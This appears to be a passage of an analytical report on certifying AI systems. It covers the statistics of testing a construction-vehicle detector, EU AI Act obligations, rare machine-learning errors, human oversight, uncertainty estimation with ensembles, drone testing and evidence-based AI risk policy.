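Billeter and colleagues showed how to get from an objective to a test, using a hypothetical product that detects vehicles on construction sites. They combined three public datasets into one set of 12,963 images with seven classes of vehicle and used 85% for training, 10% for validation and 5% for testing. The detector was YOLOv5, a widely used network that finds and classifies all objects in an image in one pass.

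The researchers aimed for a precision above 90%, averaged over the classes. They called this target "arbitrarily set" because they wanted to demonstrate an assessment, not build the best possible detector. They trained the network with mostly default settings for almost 100 passes through the data, until average precision on the validation images crossed the target. On the test images, the published values average about 87%, below the target. Some decline was likely because the researchers had used the validation score to decide when to stop training.

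In this table, the test counts are estimates, calculated as 5% of each class:

| Class | Vehicles in dataset | In test set (approx.) | Precision | Recall | mAP@50 | mAP@50-95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dump truck | 3,470 | 174 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.77 |
| Loader | 2,799 | 140 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Excavator | 3,793 | 190 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| Roller | 2,843 | 142 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.93 |
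| Mobile crane | 456 | 23 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Bulldozer | 918 | 46 | 0.89 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Grader | 787 | 39 | 0.87 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.97 |

The recall for mobile cranes rests on only about 23 vehicles. Its standard error is roughly

√(0.59 × 0.41 / 23) ≈ 0.10

so the true recall could plausibly lie anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8. Dump trucks are a different case. They are the second most common class, yet the detector missed 38% of them, and a shortage of examples can hardly be the reason. The paper does not investigate the cause.

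A precision target does not reveal this problem, because precision counts false detections but not missed vehicles. If the product is meant to warn workers, a missed dump truck is probably the more dangerous error. Applying the MOC on justifying metrics should bring up this kind of issue, and a recall target for each class would have been a better choice.

The last two columns also contain an error. Both start from intersection over union (IoU), the area where the predicted and the correct box overlap, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. The mAP@50 score accepts a detection if its IoU is at least 0.5. The mAP@50-95 score averages the results at ten thresholds:

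mAP@50-95 = (AP₀.₅₀ + AP₀.₅₅ + … + AP₀.₉₅) / 10

A stricter threshold cannot improve the result, so this average cannot exceed mAP@50. In the published table, it exceeds mAP@50 in six of the seven classes. Swapping the two rows would fix those six but create the same contradiction for rollers. The error must therefore be more than a mixed-up label, and a certifier would have to send the table back.

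Another objective requires the applicant to formalise and, if possible, measure how well the tests cover the boundary of the ODD, and to define target ranges for this coverage. Billeter and colleagues altered the images with eight kinds of general disturbance, including noise, blur, rotation and changes in brightness. They also simulated snow, fog, rain, sand and dust, each at five levels from light to heavy. They linked every disturbance to an entry in the ODD. Blur, for example, relates to camera type, and brightness to daylight or artificial light. This makes it easy to see which stated conditions lack a test.

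They report that the disturbances had a significant effect on performance, especially in combination, but give no figures. They left target ranges for performance as a next step and omitted adversarial attacks and changes in the data over time. The example therefore demonstrates a workflow but does not reach a pass or fail decision. As published, it would not meet the coverage objective, which requires target ranges.

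Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues report that they also tried the workflow on a system that classifies skin lesions. They regard the two cases as evidence that the scheme is effective and adaptable. Without results from the second case, they show at most that the team could apply the workflow to two kinds of image.

### A stricter rule for passing

The Austrian inspection company TÜV AUSTRIA has developed an audit catalogue that supplies much of what the construction example lacks. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune et al., 2025) describes its three central requirements. The applicant must define the conditions of use, including a procedure for drawing test samples from them, and set minimum performance requirements based on risk. A statistical test on independent samples must then show that the system meets these requirements.

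The sampling procedure changes what a score means. Suppose a factory paints 80% of its parts blue and 20% red. On a random sample, an inspection system could reach 80% accuracy while misjudging every red part. On a sample with equal numbers of each colour, a system with 80% accuracy must judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly.

The statistical test guards against lucky results. Suppose the minimum accuracy is 90% and a system gets 94 of 100 test cases right. If its true accuracy were only 90%, the chance of doing at least this well would be

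P(X ≥ 94) = Σₖ₌₉₄¹⁰⁰ C(100, k) · 0.9ᵏ · 0.1¹⁰⁰⁻ᵏ ≈ 0.117

This chance is above the usual 5% limit, so the system does not pass. With 188 correct answers out of 200, the accuracy is the same, but the chance falls to 3.2% and the system passes.

Under this rule, the 23 cranes in the construction vehicle test set are too few to confirm a recall above 90% for that class. Even if the detector had found all of them, a system with a true recall of 90% would do the same with a probability of 0.9²³, or about 8.9%, which is above the 5% limit. Testing each of the seven classes separately would make it more likely that at least one passes by chance, so the catalogue requires auditors to control the error rate across all tests together. The simplest correction would lower the limit for each class from 5% to about 0.7%.

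Schweighofer and colleagues report from their audits that companies often use test sets that are too small and imitate operating conditions with filters instead of using images taken under those conditions. The construction example has both faults, which are acceptable in a demonstration but would not be in a certification. ZHAW's own sheet-music detector, trained only on synthetic pages, had done far worse on real scans. Simulation is still useful because engineers can increase fog in even steps and test for rare conditions such as sandstorms without waiting for them to occur. Real images are needed to check that simulated fog affects the detector as real fog does.

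The Austrian catalogue also has weaknesses. It describes the conditions of use in words, which people may interpret differently, and relies on what an "average informed user" would understand. Like the ZHAW papers, the description of the catalogue does not report how systems performed after passing. But the catalogue's rule for passing would fit easily into the ZHAW scheme, in which applicants already state the performance they expect.

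### What the law requires

ZHAW presented certAInty as preparation for a legal requirement. Its *Developing a framework for certifying AI systems* said the EU would require certification of AI in safety-relevant areas from August 2026. A ZHAW news release also referred to "mandatory certification for high-risk AI systems".

In July 2026 the EU amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act*, a timeline updated in October 2026, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act and from 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

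The claim about certification was too broad even before the postponement. The Act requires a conformity assessment, in which the provider shows that the system meets the rules, but often lets the provider carry it out. The European Commission's *Article 43* sets out who does what:

- For seven of the eight listed areas of high-risk use, the provider assesses the system internally.
- For biometrics, the provider may do so only if it fully applies the official standards or, where available, specifications from the Commission. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation authorised to carry out such assessments.
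- For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the law for that product.

The European Union clarified in the 2026 regulation that including high-risk AI in a product does not automatically mean the product needs an outside assessment. Manufacturers can still rely on official standards instead where product law allows it.

Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues described both ZHAW examples as high-risk, but the two now fall under different rules. A skin lesion classifier sold as a medical device would follow the procedure for medical devices. The EU has moved machinery to sector-specific rules, and according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, the AI Act's technical obligations for high-risk systems no longer apply directly to machinery. A vehicle detector also counts as a safety component only if its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or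 property. A detector that only records how efficiently a site uses its excavators would not qualify.

For many companies, a certificate based on certAInty would therefore be voluntary. It could still help them organise an internal assessment or convince a customer. An outside examiner is also more likely to notice a faulty results table than the team that produced it. But only conformity with the official European standards creates a legal presumption that a system complies with the Act.

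CertX bases its assessment services on the framework, according to the ZHAW release. The poster by Denzel and colleagues shows the path from the general scheme through a customer's project to a certificate. Neither the release nor the project's papers name a certified system, so there is no public case showing how strictly CertX applies the objectives or how often systems fail.

### From a general scheme to railways

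ZHAW has since begun to work on assurance for the railway industry. ZHAW's *Verification and Validation Framework for Safe Railway AI Systems Across Their Lifecycle* describes a project with the manufacturer Stadler Signalling, which started in November 2024 with a budget of CHF 704,456. The researchers want to make AI-based railway signalling certifiable, which Stadler needs for fully automated trains. ZHAW does not call the project the successor to certAInty, but the aims are closely related, and Stefan Brunner and Carmen Frischknecht-Gruber worked on both.

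In 2026 Müller, Brunner and colleagues published *Assurance framework for safe and trustworthy AI in railway systems*. Another paper from the project, *From ODDs to simulation*, is about generating railway scenarios automatically from an ODD. The questions the general scheme left open should be easier to settle for a single industry, because a signalling manufacturer can specify the track, weather and acceptable risk much more precisely than a scheme for all AI systems can. The project is still running, and ZHAW has not announced a certified signalling system.

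## Rare errors and uncertainty in high-consequence uses

Even a certified system will sometimes be wrong, and in some uses a single error can cost lives. Stadelmann, Merkt and Barr (2026) argue in *The stochastic nature of machine learning and its implications for high-consequence AI* that such errors follow from how machine learning works. They wrote the paper for readers without technical training, especially those in the military.

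### Probable answers and strange errors

The argument runs as follows:

1. Training fits a function to a limited set of noisy examples. It looks for the weights θ that make the known answers most probable, which means maximising Σ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ; θ), where xᵢ is an input and yᵢ its correct answer.
2. The finished model returns the most probable answer to a new input, given those examples. It does not check separately whether the answer is true.
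3. It returns an answer to every input, however unfamiliar. In the paper's illustration, a curve fitted to 11 points follows the true parabola where the points are dense and drifts away from it in a gap between two of them.
4. What the model has learned comes from the examples and the engineers' design choices. Human prejudice in the examples carries over, and common sense that is missing from them stays missing.

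The authors conclude that a model can match or beat people on average and still make errors that look senseless to a person.

One example from the ZHAW research is a changed version of a well-known riddle, in which a surgeon described as a boy's father says he cannot operate on his own son. Asked how the surgeon was related to the boy, a language model answered that the surgeon was his mother, which is the correct answer to the usual riddle found all over the web. The example illustrates well how a model can give a familiar answer to a changed question, but a single answer doesn't show how often such errors occur. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took onto the ark, many answer two, although the ark was Noah's.

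Another example concerns visual inspection. If a classifier judges each image patch correctly 95% of the time and an item has 30 patches, the chance of at least one error is

1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.785

The paper infers that users should expect a wrong verdict every time. That goes too far, since about 21% of items would have no error. The calculation also assumes that errors are independent, although patches of the same item share a camera and lighting. If the errors always occurred together, they would affect only 5% of items.

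Small error rates add up, as the paper argues, but the danger depends on the type of error and how a factory combines the results for each patch. Suppose a factory checks 30 patches per item, with a 5% error rate on each, and rejects the item if any patch looks defective. A sound item then has a 78.5% chance of rejection, which is expensive. But an item with one defective patch passes only if the classifier misses that patch and raises no false alarm on the other 29, a chance of 0.05 × 0.95²⁹, or about 1.1%.

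### Statistical error without randomness

The word "stochastic" in the title can mislead. *Non-Determinism and the Lawlessness* (Cooper, Frankle and De Sa, 2022) distinguishes stochasticity from non-determinism, though the two overlap. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order, and chatbots often choose by chance among probable words. A trained image classifier with fixed weights makes no such random choices, so it gives the same output for the same image every time, apart from tiny differences in computer arithmetic.

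A deterministic model can still be wrong. Suppose 100 training images look alike, but 97 show harmless scratches and three show dangerous ones. A model that always answers "harmless" gives the most likely answer but misses every dangerous scratch. Removing randomness makes errors repeatable, which helps engineers investigate them, but it does not make them rarer. Every copy of the model will also make the same errors.

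The paper's claim that AI systems report any result with "optimistic confidence" is also too broad. The confidence scores of the group's own bank-ticket system were off by only 3.6 percentage points on average, accurate enough to help decide which tickets a person should see.

Evidence from driverless cars supports both sides of the argument. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in US cities, has published comparisons in which its cars had far fewer injury crashes than human drivers. Yet in December 2025 it recalled its software because some of the cars had driven past stopped school buses. The company said no one had been injured.

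The paper predicts this pattern of good average performance with some very odd errors. If Waymo's figures are right, its cars' odd errors do far less harm than familiar human ones, such as driving drunk, falling asleep or looking at a phone. Odd errors still matter because other people cannot easily anticipate them and a whole fleet can share them.

### Military uses and the limits of oversight

The paper discusses military uses from planning to autonomous weapons. In one hypothetical case, a system ranks a site as a likely target because it resembles hostile sites in earlier conflicts, although civilians have since begun to use it for supplies. In another, an anomaly detection system misses a slow change in movements that would worry an experienced analyst. Opponents could also plant misleading patterns in the public sources a system learns from.

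Stadelmann and colleagues recommend five principles, abbreviated as GUARD:

| Principle | Examples of what it requires |
|---|---|
| Governance | Specify who may authorise, pause or override the system |
| Uphold human dignity | Give a human reason for each grave decision, in one sentence, and keep the option to defer it |
| Anticipate error | Teach everyone involved the basics of machine learning; check whether conditions have changed |
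| Retain human agency | Require a cross-check, an alternative hypothesis or another reviewer |
| Document accountability | Record the output, its uncertainty and the reasons for the decision |

They also propose "co-learning labs", where soldiers practise with an AI system that adapts to their team. Parts of this idea conflict with their other aims. They speculate that an assistant might "disintegrate" if soldiers ignore it too often, so that the team takes its ethical advice more seriously. That would pressure people to follow advice they are supposed to question. The system would also keep changing after it was tested, so the tests would not cover its later behaviour.

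The authors acknowledge that oversight can fail. People under time pressure approve outputs without checking them, and confident people overrule correct ones. Suppose a system is wrong in a share e of cases, and a reviewer corrects a share c of these errors but wrongly overrules a share w of the correct outputs. The error rate after review is

e(1 − c) + (1 − e)w

If a system gets 2% of cases wrong, and a reviewer catches 60% of those errors but wrongly rejects 1% of the correct outputs, review lowers the error rate only from 2% to about 1.8%. If the reviewer wrongly rejects 2% of the correct outputs, review raises the error rate to about 2.8%. A more accurate system therefore needs a more careful reviewer. Teaching users about machine learning may help them catch more errors, but it may also lead them to reject more correct outputs. The paper calls for experiments on such training but reports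 none.

### How many tests a low failure rate needs

Rare errors are hard to measure. If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

After 300 tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 1%. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 tests without a failure, or about 47,000 if one fails.

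The tests must also be independent and represent actual use. Thirty thousand consecutive video frames from one sunny drive provide almost no evidence of how the model performs in fog. If developers retrain the model, they must, strictly speaking, restart the test count from zero.

Waymo's record is long enough to compare injury crashes, which are fairly common, but it is short for judging the rarest disasters. If a certain kind of accident had never happened in 100 million miles, its rate could still be as high as about 1 in 33 million miles.

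### What an ensemble can and cannot detect

Since testing cannot rule out rare errors, it would help if a system could flag doubtful outputs. One way is to train several networks separately for the same task and measure how much their outputs differ. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) proposed the now-standard version of this method. One aim was to assign high uncertainty to data far from the training set.

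*Deep ensemble inverse model for image-based estimation of solar cell parameters* (Battaglia, Comi and colleagues, including Stadelmann, 2023) used an ensemble of 17 CNNs to estimate a solar cell's electrical properties from an image of its faint glow under an applied voltage. Engineers can simulate such an image if they know the properties, but working backwards from the image is slow, so the team trained the networks on 75,000 simulated images.

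For each property, a network predicts a mean μ and a variance σ². If α is the true value, the loss is

½ log σ² + (μ − α)² / 2σ²

Predicting a large variance softens the penalty for a large error, but the logarithm raises the loss when the variance is larger than necessary. The team then combined the M networks:

σ²(ensemble) = (1/M) Σ σᵢ² + (1/M) Σ (μᵢ − μ̄)²

where μ̄ is the average of their means. The average variance reflects noise in the data, and the spread of the means reflects disagreement. For example, if three networks predict 10, 12 and 14, each with a variance of 1, the total variance is 1 + 2.67 = 3.67. If all three predict 12, it is 1, even if the true value is 20.

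When the researchers fed the ensemble's estimates back into the simulation, the resulting voltages differed from the measured ones by 0.2% on average and 10% at most. This does not show that the estimates were right, because the image depends mainly on the product of two of the properties and so cannot determine them separately. On a simulated cell whose properties were known, the ensemble got both clearly wrong, but the errors largely cancelled out in the image.

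The team had also cut artificial short circuits into the cells, and three of four measured values for these lay inside the predicted intervals. Four values are too few to show whether the intervals are reliable, since intervals that contained the true value only half the time would still contain at least three of four with a probability of 31%.

The method failed completely on two of the four real cells. These cells were slightly misaligned, so the mask marking their metal grid lines did not fit the image, and the networks averaged the properties of the metal and the surface beside it. The networks had learned from simulated images in which the mask always fitted, so adding more networks with the same training would not have solved this problem.

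*Predictive Uncertainty for Neural CAE Surrogates* (2026) explains that disagreement between networks involves no direct comparison with the training data, so networks that have learned the same mistake can agree on a wrong answer. This happened in *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates* (2026), where ten networks predicted how a car's bumper beam deforms. Nine of them agreed almost perfectly but shared a bias, and in one test run the correct value lay inside the ensemble's narrow band only 5% of the time.

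Ensembles are still among the best methods for estimating uncertainty. According to the survey *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), they became the usual benchmark partly because of *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and colleagues, 2019), which compared methods under distribution shift. In *Reliability analysis for BraTS-GoAT segmentation* (2026), disagreement among three networks rose by 23–31% on severely degraded brain scans, while a single network's confidence barely changed.

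An uncertainty estimate can also give too weak a warning of errors. In *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (2026), an ensemble's accuracy fell from 95.2% to 57.5% on heavily corrupted images and its expected calibration error rose from 0.007 to 0.206, although it did better than the other methods in the comparison. The certification scheme requires applicants to estimate uncertainty, but a certifier should also ask how the estimate behaves on inputs outside the stated conditions.

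### Operators of power, rail and air traffic

*Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli et al., 2025) examines how operators could work with AI under time pressure. Its authors include Stadelmann and staff of European grid, railway and air traffic companies. The paper discusses systems that suggest how to relieve an overloaded power line, reschedule trains after a disruption, or split and merge sectors of airspace.

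For power grids, ZHAW researchers define a "last time to decide" as the deadline minus the time an action needs to take effect. Suppose an overloaded line will disconnect in 20 minutes and the remedy takes 12. The operator then has eight minutes to decide, which is too short for effective oversight if checking the AI's suggestion takes ten.

The article warns against both too much and too little trust in AI. It also considers passive monitoring unsuitable for people, because attention fades quickly and unused skills decline. This is a problem for the certification scheme's human-on-the-loop level, where a person mainly monitors. The article suggests making the operator a "director" who gives instructions to one or more AI agents. This fits what psychologists know about attention, but the article reports no trials and acknowledges that there is little evidence on how more transparent AI affects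 people's performance.

The railway case has a more dependable safeguard in its signalling, which is independent of the rescheduling system. A bad schedule can therefore delay trains but cannot create a dangerous situation, even if the operator fails to notice the AI's error. This protection would not automatically apply to ZHAW's project with Stadler, which aims to put AI into the signalling itself.

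### Testing autonomous aircraft

*LINA’s testing infrastructure enables AI to take-off in unmanned aerial vehicles (UAVs)* (Bolck, Vollenweider and colleagues, 2026) describes LINA, a Swiss facility for testing autonomous systems, mainly drones. ZHAW researchers, including Stadelmann, wrote it with partners from research and industry.

Researchers can first test designs in simulation. Early prototypes fly in an industrial hall in Winterthur, where a motion capture system records their exact positions. More mature aircraft fly at Hegmatten airfield, in real weather, and can go beyond the pilot's line of sight. Outdoor tests matter because paragliders, birds and hobby drones do not broadcast their positions, so an aircraft has to detect them with its own sensors.

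Aviation traditionally requires the probability of catastrophic failure to be around one in a billion per flight hour. By the 3/n rule, showing this through flights alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340 years for a thousand drones flying day and night. Bolck and colleagues accept that tests may miss rare but critical failures. A test site is therefore better suited to finding faults under difficult conditions than to proving that none remain.

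ZHAW researchers recommend fallback systems and continued reporting of near misses and human interventions after approval. With a fallback, the AI alone doesn't have to be nearly as reliable. If the AI fails once in 10,000 hours and an independent backup fails once in every 100,000 times it is needed, both fail together about once in a billion hours. This calculation holds only if the failures are independent, and fog, for example, could blind two cameras at once.

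LINA applies the same procedures and measurements across tests so that regulators can compare results. This would address a shortage of evidence about AI in aircraft. However, people involved in the facility wrote the article, and it does not report how many faults the tests have found or how tested aircraft later performed.

### Evidence and public policy

Stadelmann (2025), in *Evidence-based AI risk assessment for public policy*, applies an engineer's view of AI to government. He argues that people often judge AI's risks by their hopes or fears rather than by what the technology can do. He reviews ten commonly cited risks and considers human dependence on AI and the market power of technology companies serious. He expects the effect on jobs to be manageable and calls existential risk "purely hypothetical" because he sees no plausible scientific path to artificial general intelligence.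 He mainly recommends educating people about AI, regulating its business models and funding research into AI designed around human needs.

The article is right to demand evidence but only partly provides it, since several of its assessments are brief personal judgements. It treats algorithmic bias as a well-understood problem that now needs only proper implementation, yet its author's own group had found that a plausible bias measure failed and that "blinding" a network did not make it fairer. Its view that there is no plausible path to general AI dates from 2025, and AI systems have become far more capable since.

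Others share some of his doubts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concedes that accounts of human extinction through AI are mostly vague and rarely explain step by step how it would happen. In *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, Kayser-Bril (2026) argues that companies benefit from talk of future dangers. But he recalls that tobacco companies responded to evidence of harm by asking for more research, which shows how a demand for evidence can delay action.

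For rare and irreversible harms, decisive evidence may come too late. Ten years without a catastrophe would, on their own, rule out only a yearly risk above about 26%, and only if the technology stayed the same. A clean record therefore offers little reassurance, though this does not mean the risk is high. Stadelmann's paper with Merkt and Barr advises organisations to expect errors and preserve a chance to pause before irreversible decisions. Governments should arguably do the same.

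Expert judgement is evidence, though weaker than measurement. In the survey *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), experts judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Attention to distant risks does not necessarily make people neglect present ones. According to the University of Zurich, its researchers Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi found in 2025 that people who read apocalyptic warnings about AI remained just as aware of its current harms.

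Stadelmann recommends monitoring the evidence on longer-term risks. But he does not say what findings would show that a risk is more than hypothetical, so a government following his advice would not know when to act.
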